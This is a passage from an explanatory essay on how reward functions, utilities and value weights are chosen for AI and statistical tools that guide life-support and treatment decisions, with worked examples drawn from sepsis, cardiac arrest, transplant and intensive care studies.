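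With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, policy X scores 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 100 = 20. Policy Y scores 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10. The system chooses X, and would do so even if X involved 200 burdensome days. If the developer subtracts points for each burdensome day, the ranking can change:

| Points subtracted per burdensome day | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
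| 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

Without a penalty for suffering, Policy X leads by 10 points, but it involves 14 more burdensome days. The policies therefore tie when the penalty per burdensome day is 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71 points, and Y wins at any higher penalty. One percentage point of survival is worth 2 points on this scale, so 0.71 points corresponds to about 0.36 percentage points of survival. This survival equivalent doesn't depend on the choice of 100. With rewards of plus or minus 15, the break-even penalty would be lower in points but would still equal about 0.36 percentage points of survival.

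The same rate may be easier to judge for 100 patients. Policy X saves five more lives than policy Y and adds 1,400 burdensome days, or 280 for each additional survivor. If X saves everyone whom Y would have saved, the other 95 patients bear most of those days without benefit. A person who would accept at most 280 such days to turn certain death into certain survival should be indifferent between the policies, if each extra day is equally bad. That assumption is doubtful because the twentieth day of severe pain may be worse than the second.

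People will disagree about this rate. Researchers can estimate it by asking people, for example by having them choose between hypothetical patients, but a developer who asks no one still sets a rate. The example also assumes that survival is always better than death. For a patient who would rather die than live with the expected disability, the reward for survival should be lower than the reward for death, and policy Y would then be better whatever the rate.

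### Letting language models write the reward

Two projects from 2026 try to replace hand-written formulas. Xu and colleagues had language models design the reward function. The model receives statistics about the available measurements, selects the measurements that matter for the disease and writes the scoring rule as code. The rule rewards improvement in the patient's overall condition, gives less weight to old measurements and subtracts points for intensive treatment. If two treatments have the same effect on the patient's condition, the gentler one scores higher.

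Xu and colleagues generated several candidate rules and compared them on three measures: how well the points tracked survival and organ function, whether they relied on recent data, and whether they favoured efficient treatment. Improving one measure often worsened another, so they chose the candidate closest to an ideal score on all three. A developer who cared twice as much about gentle treatment as about survival might have chosen a different rule.

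On sepsis records, the policy trained with the best of these rewards had an estimated value of −12.4, compared with −45.3 for the plus-or-minus-100 reward and −54.5 for the doctors' actual decisions. Xu and colleagues calculated these values, which aren't patient outcomes, with a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The result shows that policies trained on one AI-written standard did well on another, and both standards might omit the same important considerations.

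Penalising intensive treatment is still better than having no penalty. According to Xu and colleagues, policies trained on the older rewards tended to give higher doses. But a dose is a poor measure of suffering, because a patient on moderate ventilator settings may be terrified while another on high settings may be deeply sedated. The rule also reduces the reward for improvement as time passes, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. The constructed patient needs perhaps two more weeks, so a slow recovery would earn a smaller reward than a quick one, however much the patient might value it.

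*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated environment for testing treatment policies, similarly combines a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressor use. It reports lactate separately as a measure of safety, so users can see when a policy improves the combined score but worsens lactate, or the reverse.

### Learning preferences from clinical notes

Tan and colleagues based their reward on discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a hospital stay went. An open language model, GPT-OSS-120B, used the summaries to rate each stay from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a reward function to give more points to the higher-rated of two stays. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in ratings and to summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. The final dataset covered 25,370 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital.

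To evaluate the resulting policy, they measured how far doctors' doses had differed from its recommendations, and whether larger differences went with worse outcomes. The association with deaths in hospital was about as strong as for policies trained on survival, and the association with recovery was stronger. Each additional standard deviation of difference went with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Larger differences also went with heavier use of fluids and vasopressors. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

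Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations in old records. The sickest patients receive the highest doses, so a policy that recommends moderate doses will tend to differ most from doctors' choices in cases that were going badly anyway. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but this can't fully remove the problem.

The rating scale contains a more basic value judgment. It ranks every death below every survival, with 1 and 2 for patients who died and 3 to 5 for those who survived. A rapid, unexpected death gets a 1 because better treatment might have prevented it, while a prolonged and expected death gets a 2. This order makes sense as a rating of treatment quality, but it may be the wrong way round for someone who fears a long death in intensive care. The instructions also direct the model towards a 3 for survivors who move to hospice or comfort care,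 even if the patient wanted this.

Suppose the constructed patient would not accept a life of needing help. The stay would probably receive a 2 if the team withdrew the ventilator, and a 4 if the team continued and the patient survived with a moderate disability. A reward function learned from these scores would rate the outcome the patient did not want much higher.

Three clinicians rated 150 summaries and agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with each other. They used the same scale as the model, so their agreement shows that the model applied the scale as doctors would, but not whether the scale is right for patients. Discharge summaries contain much more about recovery than SOFA and lactate do, but they give the doctor's account of the stay and may describe a patient who was in pain throughout as having recovered well.

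### When a prediction produces its own evidence

Survival records are affected by the self-fulfilling prophecies that Prince and colleagues warn about, so a developer may not avoid these judgments by predicting survival and leaving the decision to others. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment because the prognosis is poor. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, even though nobody can learn from it whether the prognosis was wrong.

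Such a prediction can harm patients while appearing accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about radiotherapy for advanced cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it gives the treatment only to those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they don't receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

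Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone, and 60 of every 100 patients with slow-growing tumours lived for six months, compared with 40 of every 100 with fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60 for slow-growing tumours and falls to 20 for fast-growing ones. If the two groups are the same size, the model's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model appears to have improved because some patients who would have lived with radiotherapy died.

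Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a hospital used to treat everyone, now treats only patients predicted to do well, and the treatment helps every group. Conversely, if a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them die, and the model can rank patients less well as a result. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it even though it was saving lives.

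Checking calibration (whether the predicted percentages match what happens) doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The hospital would notice the mismatch, but it might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it on the new records. The forecast would fall to 20%, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would seem stronger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed any treatment decision that affects outcomes.

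The proofs cover a simplified situation, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either all patients or none. Intensive care is more complicated, but the same danger applies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to the model and comparing how all patients in both groups fare. Whoever designs the trial must still choose which outcome to measure. If the trial counts only deaths, a model that helps doctors respect the wishes of patients who would refuse further treatment might appear harmful.

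In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate how many deaths after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment were avoidable, a number nobody can observe. They studied 2,391 patients in Pittsburgh who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew treatment, or from multiple organ failure or another arrest. Groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

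At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of the cases. This is the study's main result, but a single optimistic expert was enough to place a case in that group. All the experts who reviewed a case put the chance at 1% or more in only 15.9% of cases. At least one expert saw a chance of 5% or more in 31.0% of cases, and of 10% or more in 14.2%. The typical estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common, so their own pessimism may be partly self-fulfilling.

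The timing of withdrawal is also a concern. Doctors who withdrew treatment because they expected severe brain damage did so a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered consciousness and left hospital took more than 91 hours to wake up.

A developer who trains a model on such records has to decide how to label these deaths. If the developer treats them all as proof of a hopeless prognosis, 26% of the patients count as having a good outcome. If the developer assumes they all might have recovered, the figure is 86%. Leaving them out makes the remaining patients unrepresentative. Elmer and colleagues suggest using expert estimates instead, but the experts disagreed about the 1% threshold in almost half of the cases.

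Elmer and colleagues also chose to count patients who were conscious but dependent on others when they left hospital as having a good outcome, because most patients improve in the following months. Many other studies of cardiac arrest count dependence at three or six months as a poor outcome. Elmer and colleagues stress that a surrogate may rightly choose to withdraw treatment even when recovery is possible. The constructed patient's surrogate could accept a 40% chance of survival as accurate and still refuse further treatment, but a later model would learn from that death as if the chance had been zero.

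### How far ahead to count: the UK liver score

In 2018, the UK's transplant service, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score for deciding who should be offered a donated liver. It estimates how much of the next five years a patient would live with the available liver, and how much without a transplant. The difference is the patient's expected benefit. The score ignores survival beyond five years, though it seems a fair way to balance need against the chance of success.

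In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a liver transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 60-year-old would live 2 without and 4 with. If the developer trains the system to maximize years gained over those five years, the older patient gets the liver, because they gain two years and the younger patient gains one. If the developer instead counts years gained over a whole lifetime, the younger patient might gain 24 and the older one 10, which would reverse the order.

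The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that some doctors and patients thought the score put younger adults at a disadvantage. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a similar criticism in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, and pointed to the five-year limit as a cause. A short horizon can be defended because forecasts are less reliable over longer periods, and because counting whole lifetimes would put older patients at a disadvantage instead. The choice of horizon therefore depends partly on how much priority young people deserve, which can't be determined from survival data.

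### Whose goals: Watson for Oncology

A target can also be wrong for a particular patient even if it suits most. IBM's Watson for Oncology, now mainly of historical interest, sorted cancer treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those it advised against. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train it. In 2018, the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. The ethical debate about Watson remains relevant because it would apply even to a system that made no medical mistakes.

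The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall began that debate with *Computer knows best?* (2019). She argued that Watson ranked treatments by how well they prolonged life, and that many patients have other priorities, such as avoiding side effects. If the ranking contains a fixed, hidden value judgment, medicine risks returning to the paternalism that shared decision-making was meant to replace. She proposed "value-flexible" systems, which would take each patient's goals into account when ranking treatments. She thought such systems might even improve on current practice by prompting doctors and patients to talk about what matters.

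In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall confused AI in general with machine learning and overlooked how large amounts of data could make treatment more personal. He also argued that she failed to distinguish advice from decisions. Watson gave evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient remained free to choose something else. McDougall answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

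Di Nucci is right that a ranking doesn't force anyone to follow it. His distinction works best when the people receiving the advice know which goal it serves. If the constructed patient's surrogate sees only that a system recommends continuing treatment, they may take this for a medical finding and feel they need a medical reason to refuse. Debrabander and Mertes (2022) argue in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* that the way Watson presented its results could itself affect a patient's autonomy.

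McDougall's proposal seems the better default for decisions about life support, but it is hard to carry out. In the example of policies X and Y, a value-flexible system would let the surrogate enter how bad the patient would find a burdensome day, and would switch its recommendation from X to Y at 0.71 points. The system would need data on how many burdensome days each policy causes, so hospitals would first have to record pain and distress as regularly as they record lactate.

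## Putting weights on survival, disability and suffering

A value-flexible system needs an estimate of how much a patient would give up to avoid a lasting disability or a day of suffering. Few people can name a figure when asked directly, so researchers ask them to choose between hypothetical options and infer the figure from their choices.

### Trading risk and trading time

The two best-known methods place states of health on a scale where full health counts as 1 and death as 0. In the standard gamble, a person compares living in a poorer state of health for certain with taking a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them immediately. The interviewer changes *p* until the person finds the two options equally attractive, and that value of *p* is the utility of the poorer state. Suppose someone who imagines living with the constructed patient's disability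 would take the treatment if it worked 90% of the time, refuse it at 70%, and be unable to choose at 80%. The disability then has a utility of 0.8, because the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. If the same person considers seven years in full health as good as ten years with the disability, the utility is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

The two answers can differ without either being a mistake. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people find probabilities difficult and may dislike risk. Someone who is very afraid of dying will require a higher *p*, which makes the disability look milder than they find it. The time trade-off avoids this but assumes that the value of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts, although a person might tolerate for one year what they couldn't bear for ten. According to *The time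 horizon matters*, researchers most often ask about ten years. The constructed patient could expect only one to five years even before this illness, so in the usual question they would be trading years they don't expect to live.

Interviewing every patient takes too long, so analysts commonly survey a sample of people and apply the average. Yu and colleagues note that a patient's utility may differ from the average, and that applying the average to that patient then raises a problem of autonomy.

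### Multiplying years by utility

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) weight each year of life by its utility, so four years at 0.7 make 2.8 QALYs. Suppose the constructed patient has a 40% chance of surviving, would live three more years if they survived, and would rate life with the disability at 0.7. Continuing treatment then yields 0.4 × 3 × 0.7 = 0.84 QALYs on average, while withdrawing it yields roughly none.

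The suffering hardly changes this result. Two weeks is about 0.04 of a year, so if each day is as bad as a healthy day is good, the suffering subtracts 0.04 QALYs and leaves 0.80. Withdrawal would come out ahead only if each day were more than about 22 times as bad as a healthy day is good. Anyone who thinks two weeks of severe suffering could by itself justify withdrawal has to accept a weight that large or reject this way of adding up days.

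The sign of the utility matters much more. If the patient would rate the disability at −0.2, slightly worse than death, continuing yields 0.4 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.24 QALYs, and withdrawal is better even if the two weeks are painless.

### What cancer patients would trade

Doctors began to use such methods at the bedside because advice based on survival rates alone was wrong for some patients. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Patients may be more likely to survive five years with surgery than with radiation, but some die from the operation. The patients were so averse to a risk of immediate death that radiation seemed the better choice for several of them.

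This can be rational, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose surgery kills 10% of patients at once and gives the rest six years, while radiation gives everyone five. Surgery has the higher average, 5.4 years. But a patient who cares mostly about the next few years might value five years at 95% of what six are worth. If six years are worth 1, radiation is worth 0.95 to that patient and surgery 0.90.

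McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) later studied choices about treating cancer of the larynx. About 60% of patients survived three years after the larynx was removed, but they lost their normal speech. Radiation preserved the voice, but only 30% to 40% survived that long. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business managers, and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voice. A simplified version of the calculation takes 35% as the survival rate with radiation and values life with a normal voice at 1, so radiation is worth 0.35. Surgery is worth 0.60 × *u*, where *u* is the utility of life without normal speech. The two treatments tie when *u* is 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.58. In this calculation, only someone who rates life without normal speech below 0.58 should choose radiation.

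Wise, Fried and colleagues, in *Speech and Survival*, objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. In a later study of people who had lost their larynx, *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, but 46% of the health professionals thought their patients would make this trade. The 20% matches the 1981 figure, but this may be a coincidence because the questions differed. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, published in 2026, patients cared most about being able to swallow, slightly less about length of life, and much less about voice. A system that scored only survival and speech would leave out swallowing.

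The wording of the question also affects the answer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) found that all three groups they tested considered surgery substantially more attractive, relative to radiation, when the same outcomes were described as chances of living rather than chances of dying. Utilities therefore depend partly on how they are elicited, and a developer who collects them should check whether they change when the question is reworded.

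### States worse than death

Many seriously ill people rate some outcomes below zero, meaning worse than death. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post by one of the investigators, describes a survey of 180 such patients in a Philadelphia hospital. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 54% of needing care around the clock. More than 70% rated life in a wheelchair as somewhat or much better than death. The constructed patient's likely future, with some help each day, falls between a wheelchair and constant care, so these results don't show whether such patients would rate it as better or worse than death.

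The ordinary standard gamble can't produce a negative utility, but a reversed version can. The person chooses between certain death and a gamble that gives full health with probability *p* and the state being rated otherwise. If they find the two options equally good when *p* is 0.2, the gamble is worth the same as death, so 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *u* = 0 and *u* is −0.25. The scale has no lower limit. Someone who needs a 90% chance of full health to accept the gamble gives the state a utility of −9, which offsets nine people's ratings of 1 in an average. Before averaging such answers, a developer has to decide how much influence the most fearful respondents should have.

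People's treatment choices also suggest negative utilities. In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, 98.7% of participants would accept a treatment with little burden that restored their current health. Of these, 74.4% would refuse it if it might leave them with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if the impairment was cognitive. The risk of impairment deterred more people than the risk of death, which makes sense if many of them consider impairment worse than death. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of older Americans in a long-running survey would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain.

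Some of the aversion is to intensive care itself. *Seriously Ill Patients' Willingness to Trade Survival Time* (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2020) asked patients whether they would rather live five more years and die in intensive care after three weeks on a ventilator, or live four more years and die at home. According to Becker's Hospital Review (*Seriously ill patients prefer shorter life to death in ICU, study finds*), 86% chose the four years, while about 11% would give up no time at all. Those who chose four years gave up a year to avoid three weeks on a ventilator, or about 17 days of life for each ventilator day. They also gained a death at home, so the ventilator doesn't account for the whole trade. Still, next to a ratio of 17, the weight of 22 that the constructed case required no longer looks absurd.

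### Objections to the numbers

Disabled people and others object that QALYs discriminate. Suppose two patients would each live ten more years with treatment, and one of them already has a disability that the scoring system rates at 0.7. Treatment gains that patient 7 QALYs and the other patient 10. If the hospital has one bed and wants the most QALYs, it gives the other patient the bed because of the first patient's disability. The objection is stronger if the 0.7 rating came from people who have never lived with the condition.

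The objection has much less force when a single patient weighs their own future, because nobody competes with them and using their own rating passes no judgment on anyone else's life. It still applies to rationing, where one proposal is to count every added year equally, whatever the patient's disability. But unless the scoring gives separate credit for better function, a treatment that saves people but leaves them disabled then scores the same as one that saves them and restores their health. Most people, including most disabled people, would want the second treatment for themselves. Even so, when allocating beds, counting years equally seems a lesser problem than giving less weight to years lived with a disability.

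People may also be bad at imagining illness. The investigator who wrote the CHIBE post warns that patients asked about incontinence may think only about that and underrate their ability to adapt, so their ratings could be too low. But not everyone adapts. In *Quality of life and life satisfaction are severely impaired*, a small study at one centre, a third of patients who had ended up on long-term ventilation would have preferred to die. Studies of survivors also can't include people who died or can no longer answer. It seems better to tell people how those living with a condition rate it, and then ask again, than to raise their ratings for them.

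Calling a state worse than death does not always mean wanting treatment to stop. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments* warns against reading such statements literally when patients with permanent cognitive loss left no specific wishes. Clinicians sometimes make the judgment for the patient. In *Surrogate Wars*, Fiester uses the term "value-negative existence" for a life in which clinicians think pain outweighs any benefit. A developer who trains a system on clinicians' decisions builds in such judgments, even though the patients did not make them.

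The deepest objection is that two weeks of terror and the chance to meet a grandchild can't be measured in a common unit. Suppose someone can't decide between continuing treatment and comfort care. If the two were exactly equal for them, adding one expected day of life to one option should make them prefer it, but often it wouldn't. In those cases the person is unable to compare the options rather than indifferent between them, and the standard gamble records both inability and indifference as a tie.

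Defenders reply that the team must act anyway, and that any choice implies a rate of exchange. That is true, but it doesn't show that the person held that rate beforehand. A system could accept a range of weights. If the constructed patient would rate life with the disability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, continuing comes out ahead at both ends in the QALY sum above, unless suffering gets a very heavy weight. If the range ran from −0.2 to 0.5, the sum wouldn't settle the choice, and a single answer would rest on an invented preference.

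### Learning weights from doctors

The Dutch tool that supplied the features of the constructed case takes its weights from doctors. Thoral and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, which infers from people's choices between options how much each feature of a case counts. They argue that doctors often can't explain a hard ethical decision because they made it partly by intuition, and that hospital records don't contain the features doctors use.

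From May 2022 to August 2023, intensive care doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals met with choice-modelling specialists to list the criteria. After 23 doctors tried a pilot, the team revised the criteria and replaced the narrative cases with forms that set out each criterion. Twenty-six intensivists and 10 fellows (doctors training in intensive care) completed the final version. Each made a choice in 25 cases, for a total of 900 choices. Software selected the combinations of features that would give the most information about the weights, leaving out medically implausible ones.

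The multinomial logit model gives "continue" and "one-week trial" each a score and fixes the score of "withdraw" at zero. Each criterion has levels numbered from 0, and the model multiplies the level by a coefficient. The last two columns below show what each criterion contributes for the constructed patient, using the coefficients for all participants.

| Criterion | Patient's level | Continue | Trial |
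|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 7.28 | 3.55 |
| Further stay in intensive care | A couple of weeks (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical situation | No improvement (1) | 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Age | 70 (2) | −3.70 | −1.94 |
| Frailty at admission | Mild (1) | −1.08 | −0.32 |
| Life expectancy before admission | 1–5 years (1) | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Suffering | Severe (1) | −1.14 | −0.39 |
| Heart impairment | Slight (1) | −0.85 | −0.22 |
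| Lung impairment | Moderate (1) | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Kidney impairment | None (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Neurological impairment | Moderate disability (1) | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| Tube feeding | Not needed (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patient or family values | Disability possibly acceptable (0) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.22** | **0.65** |

(The totals use the unrounded contributions.) "No improvement" adds points because the alternative on the form is deterioration.

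To turn scores into shares, the model raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the sum. For the constructed patient this gives 1.24 for continuing, 1.91 for a trial and 1 for withdrawing, which add up to 4.15. The shares are therefore 30%, 46% and 24%. Changing the suffering and the patient's values gives the following results:

| Suffering | Disability | Continue | Trial | Withdraw |
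|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Possibly acceptable | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Limited | Possibly acceptable | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Severe | Most likely unacceptable | 4% | 21% | 76% |
| Limited | Most likely unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |

Rounding makes some rows add up to 99% or 101%. Relieving the patient's suffering would make continuing treatment the doctors' most common choice if the disability was acceptable, but would make little difference if it wasn't. In the comparison between continuing and withdrawing treatment, an unacceptable disability counts almost three times as much as severe suffering.

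Age also has a large effect. All else equal, the model predicts that 7% of the doctors would withdraw treatment from a 55-year-old and 52% from an 85-year-old. Severe suffering affects the choice to continue or withdraw about as much as nine extra years of age. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more than it did, and suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit and age to decide how long to continue treatment. Expected length of stay had no significant effect in the experiment, although doctors had said during the planning sessions that it would matter.

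The finished tool runs in a web browser. Besides showing the percentages, it colours each criterion the doctor enters. Green criteria favour continuing and red ones favour stopping, with deeper colour for larger effects. Any explanation of the output has to make clear that the colours show how doctors respond to a criterion, not whether they are right to respond that way.

### What the shares mean

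The shares are predictions of what colleagues would choose for a patient described this way. The 46% for a trial is neither the probability that a trial is the right decision nor the patient's chance of survival, which is not among the twelve criteria. A doctor who withdrew treatment from an 85-year-old in the experiment may have expected the patient to die anyway, or may have thought survival worth less at that age. The age coefficient mixes the two, so these weights don't separate probability from utility. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't explain why doctors considered a criterion relevant.

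The same shares of doctors can also be summarized in ways that favor opposite choices. For the constructed patient, 76% of doctors would keep the ventilator going for at least another week, and 70% would not agree to continue it without a set end. Thoral and colleagues also built a two-option model that counts a trial as continuing, so it matches the first figure. The framing experiment of 1982 suggests that a surrogate who heard only one of these figures might lean toward the choice it seemed to support.

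The model fits the choices moderately well. Its adjusted McFadden's ρ², which compares it with guessing evenly among the options, is 0.25, and Thoral and colleagues call this a good fit. Their published figures imply that the model gave the option a doctor actually picked a geometric mean probability of about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. The model leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained, and this comparison uses the same 900 choices that produced the coefficients.

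The model also uses one set of weights for all the doctors and treats their remaining differences as random, so the 24% who would withdraw may not be a group with a distinct view. The separate models for intensivists and fellows suggest that real differences exist. For the constructed patient, the intensivists' coefficients predict that 29% would continue, 44% would choose a trial and 27% would withdraw. The fellows' coefficients predict 14%, 75% and 12%. The fellows' model is based on only 250 choices by ten people, so the size of this gap is very uncertain, but Thoral and colleagues found a significant overall difference between the two groups. They found no significant difference between the two hospitals.

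### Where the Dutch weights may mislead

The hypothetical cases left out the disease and other factors that affect real decisions, such as bed shortages, religion and earlier meetings with the family. Each case described a single moment, while doctors on a ward see a patient change over time. It is unclear from this study whether the 36 doctors would make the same choices at the bedside as they did on the form.

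A more technical weakness is the model's linear coding, which assumes that an increase in age from 40 to 55 affects doctors as much as one from 70 to 85, and treats steps on the other scales the same way. Thoral and colleagues found in further analyses that age, life expectancy, lung impairment and kidney impairment don't follow this pattern, but they kept linear coding for simplicity. If being 70 counted a fifth less than linear coding implies, the share who would withdraw for the constructed patient would fall from 24% to 16%.

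Some coefficients are also imprecise. Severe suffering might reduce the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by as little as a quarter or as much as 86%, according to its 95% confidence interval. A screen that shows "24%" leaves out this uncertainty.

Doctors also enter on the form the impairment they expect after intensive care, but not whether the patient already had it. Someone who has lived contentedly with a moderate disability for twenty years gets the same deduction as someone who would acquire it now. Without that deduction, the predicted share for withdrawal in the constructed case falls from 24% to 17%. The objection about disability discrimination therefore applies to this tool as well as to QALYs, although doctors who know such a patient could partly correct for the deduction.

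Pressure to agree with the majority is harder to measure. Thoral and colleagues found no large studies of peer pressure on doctors' end-of-life decisions, but one study of professional networks suggests at least a modest influence. To reduce this pressure, the tool shows percentages instead of giving advice, but the percentages might increase it for a doctor who learns that only 4% of colleagues agree with them. If doctors then move towards the common choice, a later experiment will record more agreement than they would have reached independently, and an updated tool will show an even larger majority.

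### Whose weights should count

Doctors know more than most people about what intensive care is like, but their weights don't necessarily match the public's. Thoral and colleagues claim that the public withdraws treatment more readily than doctors, but the study behind their claim supports it only for patients with a good outlook.

*Intensive care doctors and nurses personal preferences for Intensive Care* (Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 233 doctors and 747 nurses in 13 Australian units about what they would want for themselves, and compared their answers with those of 984 members of the public who had taken an almost identical survey. When the risks of death and disability were low, the public was more likely than staff to choose to stop treatment. As the outlook worsened, staff's choices shifted much more than the public's. An 80% risk of ending up in residential care,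 compared with a 20% risk, multiplied the staff's odds of stopping by about 6 and the public's by about 2. When the outlook was poor, staff were more likely to stop. Replacing doctors' weights with the public's in a tool would therefore lead to more withdrawals of treatment for patients with a good outlook and fewer for those with a poor one.

Both groups cared most about independence. Based on the published odds for staff, about 11% would stop treatment in the most favourable case. Raising only the risk of death from 20% to 80% increases that share to about 19%, while raising only the risk of residential care to 80% increases it to about 42%.

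In 23% of doctors' answers and 27% of nurses', staff thought their unit would continue aggressive treatment that they would refuse for themselves. The reverse was true in only 7% and 4%. In a 2026 survey, *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, 76% of 296 intensive care doctors said they would refuse long-term ventilation if they had an incurable terminal illness. The response rate was below 30%, and terminal illness is a much bleaker prospect than the constructed patient's. Still, developers will probably build different systems from the same staff depending on whether they ask "What would you do?" or "What would you want?"

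The choice of respondents also matters within a profession. In the Australian study, staff with children under five had 42% lower odds of stopping treatment, and women had 38% higher odds than men. The Dutch team recorded only role and hospital, because European privacy law restricts collecting data such as religion and ethnicity. Nobody can therefore tell how much such differences affected its weights.

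The public doesn't have a single set of weights either. Kenny, Street and Hall (2025), in *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, asked 1,502 Australian adults to judge the last months of imaginary cancer patients. After setting aside 432 who seemed to answer at random, they found four groups. About a third (33.5%) favoured longer survival however the patient spent the time, 26.1% would accept a shorter life in exchange for less time in hospital or completely incapacitated at home, 22.5% strongly favoured palliative care, and 17.9% strongly opposed using it. An average of these preferences would describe hardly any of the respondents. A model with more groups fitted the data better, but the researchers chose four because they were easy to interpret.

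Kenny and colleagues defend using the public's views to plan services, partly because patients' preferences shift as their disease progresses, but they consider the patient's own preferences essential to individual decisions. That division seems right. If a full unit must choose between two patients, neither patient's weights can settle the choice, and the people who pay for the bed and may one day need it have a claim to be heard. When the only question is whether the constructed patient should go on, that patient's weights should replace everyone else's, and a group's weights are at best a starting point for discussion.

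The Dutch tool allows for this with its criterion for values. But that criterion covers "patient or family values", and these can differ. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (Goldberg, Macis and colleagues, 2025) found that many people in the US deciding for someone else relied on their own experiences or values instead of that person's stated wishes. A surrogate who does this could move the tool's predicted share for withdrawal from 24% to 76% without providing any information about the patient's values.

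The criterion also has only two levels, with no option for "unknown", so a doctor using the tool for the constructed patient has to guess. Averaging the results for the two levels, treated as equally likely, gives 17% for continuing, 33% for a trial and 50% for withdrawing. Doctors who recognised their uncertainty might choose differently, because a trial would give them a week to find out which level applies.

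## Setting the probability at which to act

Once a patient, or someone speaking for them, has weighed survival against suffering, a doctor can use those weights to set a decision threshold, the probability of success above which continuing treatment is the better choice for that patient. The doctor then compares the forecast with that threshold. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the rule in the 1970s for doctors who must decide whether to treat without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation, which needs little change for a patient on a ventilator.

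### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient survives with a life they would accept. *B* is the gain if treatment succeeds and *H* is the harm if it fails, each compared with withdrawing treatment now. Continuing is better on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Rearranging gives

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so nobody has to put an absolute number on either.

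The doctors gave the hypothetical patient a 40% chance of survival. Suppose 5 of those percentage points represent survival in a state the patient would find unacceptable. That leaves a 35% chance of acceptable survival and a 65% chance of failure. If the patient considers failure a quarter as bad as success is good, the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, and the team should continue. If the patient considers failure as bad as success is good, the threshold is 50% and the team should withdraw, even though the forecast is the same and just as accurate. If success is worth 100 points, the expected value of continuing is 35 − 16 = 19 points in the first case and 35 − 65 = −30 in the second.

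| Harm of failure ÷ gain from success | Threshold | Choice at a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | Continue |
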